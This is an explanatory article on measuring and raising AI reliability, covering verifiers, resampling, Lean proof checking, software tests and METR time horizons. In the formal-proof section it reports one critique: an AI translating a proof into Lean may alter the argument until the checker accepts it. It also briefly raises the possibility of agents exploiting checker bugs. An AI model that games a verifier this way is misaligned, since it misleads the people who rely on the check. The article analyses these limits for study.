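Large gains in percentage points can be small when measured in nines. On FrontierMath, using ten times the tokens cut the failure rate from about 49% to 37.5%. If the failure rate kept falling at that pace as a power law, the exponent would be about 0.12, and each extra nine, a tenfold cut in failures, would take roughly 300 million times the tokens. The test had only 12 problems, so this extrapolation is an illustration rather than a forecast.

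Errors on easy tasks may not follow the same curve, because they often have different causes. A model may fail a hard problem because it hasn't found a solution, and more search may find one. On an easy task, it may misread the request or rely on a false fact, then stop without detecting the mistake. More reasoning helps with these errors only if the model uses it to re-examine its answer.

Models sometimes repeated wrong answers even when told they were wrong. In the SWE-Bench Pro runs with feedback, 99% of failures ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and 1% because it ran out of tokens. Repeated answers ended 92% of failures on Humanity's Last Exam, 86% on FrontierMath and 61% on TerminalBench. Some of these models may have had no other answers to try, and extra tokens would probably not have helped much.

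The experiment was also too small to measure rare errors. Each model made at most 500 runs per benchmark under each feedback condition. At an error rate of 0.2%, 500 runs would contain about one failure, so a tenfold improvement would be undetectable.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. Such consistency is closer to what unsupervised use requires. But a task counted as within reach if a model solved it in as few as two of five runs, so the finding mostly concerns tasks that models still fail fairly often.

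### The error rate after a check

Extra attempts are most useful when there is a way to identify a good one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that, with enough attempts, an older Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 98% of 128 maths problems, but a majority vote chose the correct answer for only about 43%.

In generate-and-check, a model produces an output and a verifier accepts or rejects it. Three quantities determine how many accepted outputs are wrong:

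- p is the share of outputs that are correct before the check.
- f is the false-accept rate, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts.
- t is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts.

Wrong accepted outputs make up (1 − p)·f of all outputs, and correct accepted outputs make up p·t. The error rate among accepted outputs is therefore

(1 − p)·f/((1 − p)·f + p·t)

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, and a verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones (t) and 5% of the wrong ones (f). If 80% of the outputs are correct, the verifier accepts 7,600 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones, so 1.3% of accepted outputs are wrong. If a weaker model gets only 20% correct, the verifier accepts 1,900 correct outputs and 400 wrong ones, so 17% of accepted outputs are wrong. The error rate is much higher with the weaker model because a larger share of the outputs being checked is wrong.

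Odds make the effect of several checks easier to see. Before checking, the odds that an output is wrong are (1 − p)/p. Each independent verifier multiplies them by f/t, which is 1/19 in this example.

| Correct before checking | Errors after one verifier | Errors after two independent verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.003% |

This exponential decline, described in the first section, requires the second verifier to make different mistakes from the first. If half of the wrong outputs that pass the first verifier would always pass the second too, the second check would cut the error rate only from 1.3% to about 0.7%. Each check also rejects some correct outputs, and two verifiers with t = 95% together reject nearly 10% of them.

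### Resampling until something passes

A developer can replace a rejected output by asking the model to try again until the verifier accepts something. If each attempt has the same p, f and t, this does not change the error rate among accepted outputs. Let r be the chance that the verifier rejects an attempt. The chance that the first accepted output is wrong is

(1 − p)·f·(1 + r + r² + …) = (1 − p)·f/(1 − r)

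The chance of acceptance, 1 − r, equals (1 − p)·f + p·t, so this is the formula above. In the example, resampling takes an average of 1.3 attempts at p = 0.8 and 4.3 at p = 0.2. More tasks get an answer, but the error rates among those answers remain 1.3% and 17%.

Resampling can raise the error rate when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the model always gets 80% of tasks right and always gets the other 20% wrong. With one attempt per task, 1.3% of accepted outputs are wrong, as before. But if the model keeps retrying the tasks it always gets wrong, each new wrong output has another 5% chance of being accepted. With up to three attempts per task, 3.4% of accepted outputs are wrong, and with up to ten, 9%. With no limit, every task ends with an accepted output and 20% of them are wrong, the same error rate as with no verifier.

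Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argued that verifiers which accept some wrong outputs limit resampling in this way. They tested models on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, using each task's original automatic tests as the verifier. They then used extended versions with many more tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to identify which accepted programs were correct. The researchers collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

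Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. For some models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

The researchers then scored a correct program as +1 and an accepted wrong one as −c, where c ranged from 0 to 8. Delivering an accepted program raises the expected score only if its chance of being wrong is below 1/(1 + c), which is 11% at c = 8. Tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder and so more likely to end with a wrong program. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for extra attempts, and for some weak models it was zero.

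The experiment used older models and human-written tests, but the paper's central argument is algebraic, so it also applies to newer models whenever the verifier accepts some wrong outputs.

### Stronger models and other verifiers

Iyengar repeated the programming test with 17 models and measured the false-accept rate directly. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models apparently make subtler mistakes that tests are less likely to catch. He found the same pattern on two other sets of programming tasks.

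Iyengar describes this as a replication of the 2024 result, but the two studies measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept (f), which rises. Suppose the tests accept all correct programs. A model that is 10% accurate with f = 1.5% then has an error rate of 12% after testing, and one that is 90% accurate with f = 31% has an error rate of 3.3%. The stronger model still has the lower error rate, but the tests remove only about two thirds of its errors. A developer who measured f on an older, weaker model would therefore overestimate the share of a newer model's errors that the tests catch.

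When a verifier gives a score instead of a pass or fail, adjusting the passing threshold can reduce its tendency to accept more wrong answers from a larger model. Iyengar compared how 19 scoring models treated wrong maths answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. After Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, 9 did.

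Language models are often much weaker verifiers than tests. On a set of maths answers, a judge chosen at random from a group of eight accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. Taking the majority verdict from nine calls to these judges did slightly worse, accepting 95.5% of correct answers and 53% of wrong ones, because the judges shared many mistakes. On a set of hard science questions, however, nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one call and slightly more correct ones. With 64 attempts at each question, using nine calls instead of one raised the final success rate by 4.8 points.

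A strict verifier can also lower the success rate by rejecting correct work. Iyengar tested a model-based check on software fixes written by an agent. With one attempt per problem, the check lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

His results also show that an early curve can be misleading. He fitted a power law to the success rate over 32 attempts per task and extended it to 8,192, using a simulated verifier that accepted some wrong answers. The prediction was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points because the predicted rate kept rising after real success had levelled off. A formula that included the verifier's mistakes was off by 1.9 points. The gap was smaller with real programming tests, where the power law was off by 2.8 points and the formula by 2.1. When the system chose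 the attempt with the highest score, the power law was more accurate than the formula.

A verifier can't select a correct answer if every attempt is wrong. In a widely used benchmark of 500 software problems, Iyengar found 26 that none of 175 submitted systems had solved.

### Formal proof

The strongest verifier in wide use is a proof checker. Mathematicians write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception to their argument because they assume the false-accept rate is zero (f = 0). The formula then gives an error rate of zero for resampling, however rarely the model succeeds.

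A verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers is especially valuable on hard problems. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts. To keep the error rate among accepted proofs at 0.1%, the verifier could accept only about one in ten million wrong proofs. Ordinary tests and model judges accept wrong answers far more often than that.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal model, some with Lean proofs. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the release covered 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it.

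About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, confirms that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. This fits the idea that formal proof prevents such mistakes, but it is weak evidence because all three withdrawals came from one error, and a manuscript chosen at random would have had about a 55% chance of having no Lean code.

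### Whether the theorem says what was meant

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what someone meant to prove. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Lean version also allows zero, because Lean's natural numbers include it, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

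That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added the condition that n is also less than 3, no number would meet both conditions, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of it.

Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. Xena describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author knew of nobody who had carefully checked all of them.

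A formal proof may also cover less than the accompanying paper. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports on six OpenAI papers about unusual four-dimensional spheres. The Lean proof establishes one counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture, while the papers also claim that infinitely many such spheres exist.

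Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the formal proof does not show that the written one is correct. Their example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, where they say the written and formal proofs do not match. The mismatch does not make the theorem false if the Lean version states it correctly, but it matters to anyone who relies on the written argument.

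They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. The proof rules out a method that always works, as the diagonal arguments in the theory section do, but it does not measure how often translations go wrong.

The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, a false proof passed both Lean's kernel and an older version of an independent checker because each had a different bug, according to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). De Moura, who created Lean, reports that its developers fixed the kernel bug and that the other checker's bug had been fixed a week earlier. The independence calculation above would have given such a double failure an extremely low probability because it assumes that errors arise by chance. Someone searching for a proof that passes both checkers can instead look for weaknesses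 in each.

Lean now comes with four additional checkers. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) explains that one of them, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that its rules cannot lead to a contradiction. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the software that compiles and runs the checker could still have bugs. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

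For most users, a wrong formal statement is now probably a bigger risk than a faulty proof checker. More compute can help find a proof, but someone still has to decide how to state the theorem.

### Software tests

Most software has tests instead of proofs. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests can catch an error only if one of the chosen inputs triggers it. A function that calculates averages might pass every test and still crash on an empty list if none of the tests used one.

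Random inputs help find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing the fault. Repeating the same tests adds no information if the program is deterministic. Having the model write the tests may not help either, since the same misreading of the task could affect both the program and the tests. Stroebl and colleagues left open how model-written tests would change their results.

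A proof can cover every input. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. Such a proof establishes only the property stated in the theorem. For example, a proof that decompressing a file always restores the original would not show that the compressed file was any smaller.

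### Replacing the model with a tool

Developers can also use ordinary software instead of the model for steps that the software does perfectly. A calculator would have prevented the recurring mistake in the juggler problem from the first section. A Python interpreter can count, convert units and work out dates. Constrained decoding, which lets a model choose only tokens that fit a required format, prevents badly formatted data.

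Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, reviewed about 60 published results and found that tools such as calculators mostly remove one kind of error and leave others. A calculator correctly computes the sum it receives, but the model may have entered the wrong sum. If arithmetic slips make 0.5% of answers wrong and misread questions make another 0.1% wrong, a calculator cuts the error rate from 0.6% to 0.1%, and more arithmetic tools would not lower it further.

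Failures are often concentrated in a few categories. In one set of programming tasks, two types of error accounted for 86% of failures across 14 models. To estimate what a set of fixes could achieve, Arbuzov and colleagues use a simple planning formula:

share of errors removed = ln m/ln K

Here K is the number of error types and m is the number that developers fix, starting with the most common. With 17 types, fixing five removes about 57% of errors and fixing ten removes 81%. Gaining one nine means removing 90% of errors, which takes 13 fixes. Gaining two means removing 99%, which takes all 17, since fixing 16 would remove only about 98%. The formula is approximate, and real fixes can overlap or work only partly, but it shows why a few good tools can remove most errors without adding many nines.

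Developers also have to discover rare types of error before they can fix them. The researchers assume that the number of known types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. By their estimate of the growth rate, developers must examine about 15 times as many failures to find five more types, and about 220 times as many to find ten more. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from the final counts in published error catalogues, not from tracking discoveries over time. If it is roughly right, progress becomes harder as systems improve, because each failure also takes longer to appear.

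They argue that the problem is manageable for a system with a narrow, stable job, where the same types of failure recur. For a system that handles tasks of every kind, they prove that no finite set of fixes is enough if new types of failure keep appearing. Repeated fixes could make a tool for reading one supplier's invoices very reliable, but a change in the invoice format might introduce errors that the fixes don't cover.

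## Measurements of errors over long tasks

Many tasks take dozens or thousands of steps, and a single mistake can spoil the result. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error makes the whole task fail. It would then complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and a 1,000-step task almost never.

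The calculation also works in reverse, giving the longest task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write this length as

H = ln s/ln p

where p is the accuracy of one step and s is the required success rate.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
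| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 22,314 | 1,005 |

An increase in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would be hard to see on a chart, but it would double the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

Their arithmetic is right, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to remove errors. Making tasks ten times longer requires cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten, and under a power law each such cut takes a large multiple of the compute. A minimum error rate per step would also limit task length. If the rate can't fall below 0.1%, for example, the agent can't complete more than about 693 steps at 50% success.

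Assuming that every error is fatal often underestimates how frequently agents complete long tasks, because they can notice and repair mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those errors completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without repairs. Voting on each step, as in the MAKER experiment, has a similar effect.

### Keeping a running total

To measure how step accuracy changes over a long task, Sinha and colleagues designed one that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn (one exchange with the model), they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

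One study tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason first. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, first-turn accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on later turns. It made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which is an average error rate of about 4.5% per turn.

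Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, and the gains did not appear to shrink with size, although neither family had more than four sizes to compare. The prompt contained everything the models needed, so the gains did not come from larger models knowing more. The researchers suggest that larger models may have several internal circuits doing the same job, which would cancel out some errors. Taking a majority vote over several outputs from a smaller model did not produce the same gains.

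### Errors that follow earlier errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The cause could be the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in the models' own earlier answers. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect. But models of all sizes became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They think it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is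 likely to continue with another one. Chakrabarti found a similar pattern in long factual answers, where wrong claims were more common after other wrong claims.

Self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes others more likely, can't reduce the chance of a flawless run, because it starts only after the first mistake. It matters more for tasks where an agent could recover from a mistake, since others may follow before anyone corrects the first. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in more realistic agent tests, including GAIA and a simulated shopping site.

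Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning training rewards correct answers, which may make them less likely to imitate the preceding text. They also start their reasoning afresh on each turn, and the researchers saw no references to earlier answers in it. For models that did not reason, removing the old conversation helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

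Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words that each of several models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an error rate of about 0.01% per step, or four nines of accuracy. At that rate, it could add up only about 98 words with 99% reliability, and about 10 with 99.9%. The models tested are from 2025, and a short program could do the task perfectly. Real work involves many more possible actions at each step, so the researchers regard success on this task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

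### Time horizons

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent has an estimated 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%.

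METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve called the log-logistic to the results:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/T)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, T is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of more than five.

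A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, though errors still compound for anyone who needs all thousand answers to be right.

A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on every attempt, it would have succeeded on all six attempts at only about 1.6% of tasks and failed all six at another 1.6%. Most of its failures therefore depended on the task, and trying again would have helped with only about a third of the tasks.

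### Recent time horizons

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks, so too few hard ones were left to measure the models' limits well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues cited a doubling time of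 seven months.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which the analysis could not test.

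Most of METR's earlier tasks came with clear instructions and could be scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November tests included designing new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed ones useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons estimated from METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times longer than those OpenAI and Google have reported for their own work.

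### The missing 99% horizon

A success rate of 50% or 80% is far too low for most unsupervised use, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Very short tasks are harder to design, and human completion times on them are harder to measure reliably. The result would also be more sensitive to METR's choice of method and to faulty tasks. If mistakes made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 99% of the time.

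METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. That is a reasonable guess about growth, but estimating how long the 99% horizon is now requires an assumption about the shape of the curve for tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon.

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, where the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model in 2025. The success rate on a task of length t is then

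success rate = 2^(−t/T)

so T works like the half-life of a radioactive material. An agent with a 16-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 25% of 32-hour tasks and 12.5% of 48-hour tasks.

Ord later changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that an analysis by Gus Hamilton in early 2026 persuaded him that the hazard rate is not constant. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use to study when machines fail or patients die. It adds a shape parameter, k:

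success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, rises as a task goes on if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6. This convinced Ord, even though an extra parameter always lets a curve fit the data at least as well. At k = 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is about 40% of the rate one hour in.

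The table compares the two assumptions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task with constant hazard | Longest task with Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

The Weibull curve predicts lower success rates than constant hazard on short tasks and higher rates on long ones. On a 48-hour task, it gives this agent a 26% chance of success instead of 12.5%. If the 50% horizon were 40 hours, or one working week, the 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes under constant hazard and 2 minutes under the Weibull curve.

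GPT-5's results are closer to the Weibull curve than to a constant hazard rate. METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts 21 minutes.

The shape of the curve also affects how quickly errors on short tasks disappear as models improve. For tasks much shorter than the horizon, both formulas give a failure rate of about

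0.69·(t/T)^k

Cutting failures on a given task tenfold requires the 50% horizon to grow 10-fold if k = 1, but about 46-fold if k = 0.6. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that would take 12 months in the first case and 20 months in the second. Ord notes that k has changed little as models have improved, which gives the slower estimate some support, but that estimate assumes that the doubling continues and that the error rate on short tasks has no lower limit.

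### How uncertain the extrapolation is

The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better than a Weibull curve, but the difference is too small to settle which is right. Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. For the agent with a 16-hour 50% horizon, this would be about 50 seconds instead of 17 minutes. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

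The size of the gap depends on how the curves are fitted. If both curves pass through GPT-5's published 50% and 80% horizons, the 99% horizon is about 29 seconds with the log-logistic and 14 seconds with the Weibull, a difference of only a factor of two. Ord's factor of 20 comes from curves fitted separately to the task results. Such curves can already disagree at 80%, and even a modest disagreement there can become very large at 99%.

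The human results are another reason not to take these extrapolations literally. Hamilton's value of k for people was about 0.37. A person with a 16-hour 50% horizon would then have a 99% horizon of less than one second, which makes little sense as a measure of human work. Some of the failures behind such a low k may have little to do with task length, such as when a person misunderstands the instructions or lacks a particular skill.

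Difficulty for AI also doesn't appear to rise smoothly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

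The 99% horizon could fall in or near the flat range. If an agent succeeds on 97% of 30-minute tasks, giving it 2-minute tasks instead might barely raise its success rate. All the formulas above assume that success approaches 100% as tasks become very short. But an agent that misreads 2% of requests, whatever their length, can't reach 99% success on tasks of any length, so it has no 99% horizon.

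### Rising error rates within a run

A falling hazard rate seems to conflict with experiments in which agents get worse as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on tasks with a controlled number of steps, such as tracking account balances or making a series of edits to a text. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after an error.

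This drop could occur without a rise in the hazard rate, because average step accuracy includes runs that have already gone wrong, while the hazard rate covers only runs that have had no failure so far. If an agent records the wrong balance at step 5, its later balances may also be wrong even if it makes no new mistakes.

Mittal's results for different task lengths are better evidence. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each one to find the next. The last column of the table shows the success rate that a constant hazard rate would predict for 16 steps, which is the square of the success rate at 8 steps.

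| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps with constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |

For three of these four models, success fell faster than a constant hazard rate would predict. Judging by the percentages, each combination of model and length probably had only about 15 runs, but the gap for Qwen2.5-72B is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Mittal still describes the results as following a constant-hazard law, because that curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. However, Mittal compared it only with a sudden drop and a straight line, not with a curve whose hazard rate rises gradually. All nine models were small or old by the standards of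 late 2026, and none was a leading reasoning model.

Shortening the conversation history made the odds of success fall faster as tasks grew longer. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds by about 0.50 with a shortened history, compared with about 0.64 with the full one. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that removing old history helped models that did not reason. These results may be compatible, because shortening the history removes earlier mistakes but can also remove information the agent still needs.

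### Why a mixed set of tasks can look safer over time

The hazard rate, here the chance that a run still in progress will fail in the next hour, can rise within every run and still fall across a whole set of tasks. Suppose an agent starts 1,000 runs, half on hard tasks and half on easy ones, and the hazard rate rises steadily for both kinds. The agent fails the hard tasks early, so the runs that continue are increasingly the easy ones, which can lower the overall rate.

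| Hour | Hazard on hard tasks | Hazard on easy tasks | Hazard across all remaining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 26% |
| 2 | 55% | 2% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 3% | 14% |
| 4 | 65% | 4% | 9% |

After four hours, only 16 of the 500 hard runs are still going, compared with 452 of the easy ones. The overall hazard rate, which is an average over the remaining runs, falls because so few of them are hard, even though each run has become riskier. The same kind of averaging produced the power laws that Schaeffer and colleagues found in repeated attempts.

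METR's data probably contain such a mixture. GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others that took people about as long. The Weibull analysis also compares success on tasks of different lengths, without recording when in a run the agent failed. A value of k below 1 is therefore weak evidence that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Differences in skill among the people who attempted the tasks could similarly explain part of why k is lower for humans.

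Mixtures can also make averages misleading in the other direction. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects success rates of 42% over 8 steps and 24% over 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. The projections would make more sense as averages over many combinations of model and task, some of them almost perfectly reliable. If so, they would describe the mix Mittal tested, and an agent doing only one of those tasks could do far better or far worse.

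If the falling hazard comes from the mix of tasks rather than from the agent, an agent that has worked for three hours without an obvious mistake is probably on an easier task, but it is not safer to leave it running for longer. A company could gain more by identifying the hard tasks and giving them to people. In the invented example, the agent completes four hours of work on about 47% of all tasks but on 90% of the easy ones.

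### Steps that matter more than others

Another objection to simple compounding is that most steps don't matter much. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make this argument about the tokens in a long text. They cite studies suggesting that only about 5% to 10% of tokens are critical, such as those that state a fact or draw a logical connection. Grammar and the surrounding words largely determine the others. The chance that the whole text is correct is then about

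(1 − e_key)^m·(1 − e_non)^(n−m)

where n is the number of tokens, m is the number of critical ones, and e_key and e_non are the error rates on critical and other tokens.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, 90 of which are critical, and the model has a 0.1% chance of error on each critical token and makes no errors on the others. The whole text is correct about 91% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had the same 0.1% error rate, it would be correct about 37% of the time.

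If a fixed share of tokens is critical, success still falls exponentially with length, but more slowly than if every token were critical. For example, if 9% of tokens are critical, a 10,000-token text has 900 critical tokens and is correct about 41% of the time. The decline is slower than exponential only if the share of critical tokens shrinks as the text grows. If their number grows with the square root of the length, the same text has about 285 critical tokens and is correct 75% of the time. If their number stops growing, the risk of error stops growing too.

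Arbuzov and colleagues suggest this happens because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of important decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of critical tokens and both error rates together on one benchmark, so their curves are not fitted to data. Their argument is about text, and agents' tasks may differ. An agent fixing a program might make one critical decision about the cause of the fault and then many routine edits. An agent paying 1,000 invoices has at least one critical step per invoice, so its chance of paying them all correctly would still fall exponentially with the number of invoices.

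## Testing: how much evidence a low error rate needs

An error rate that seems to have stopped falling may have reached the limit of the test rather than a real floor, and the two look much the same on a chart. Suppose one model fails on one task in 1,000, the next on one in 10,000 and a third on one in 100,000. Each will most likely score 100% on a benchmark of 200 questions, so progress appears to have ended even though each new model makes a tenth as many errors as the one before. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can also make the measured error rate level off, because they cause some right answers to be marked wrong however good the model becomes.

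### How many trials

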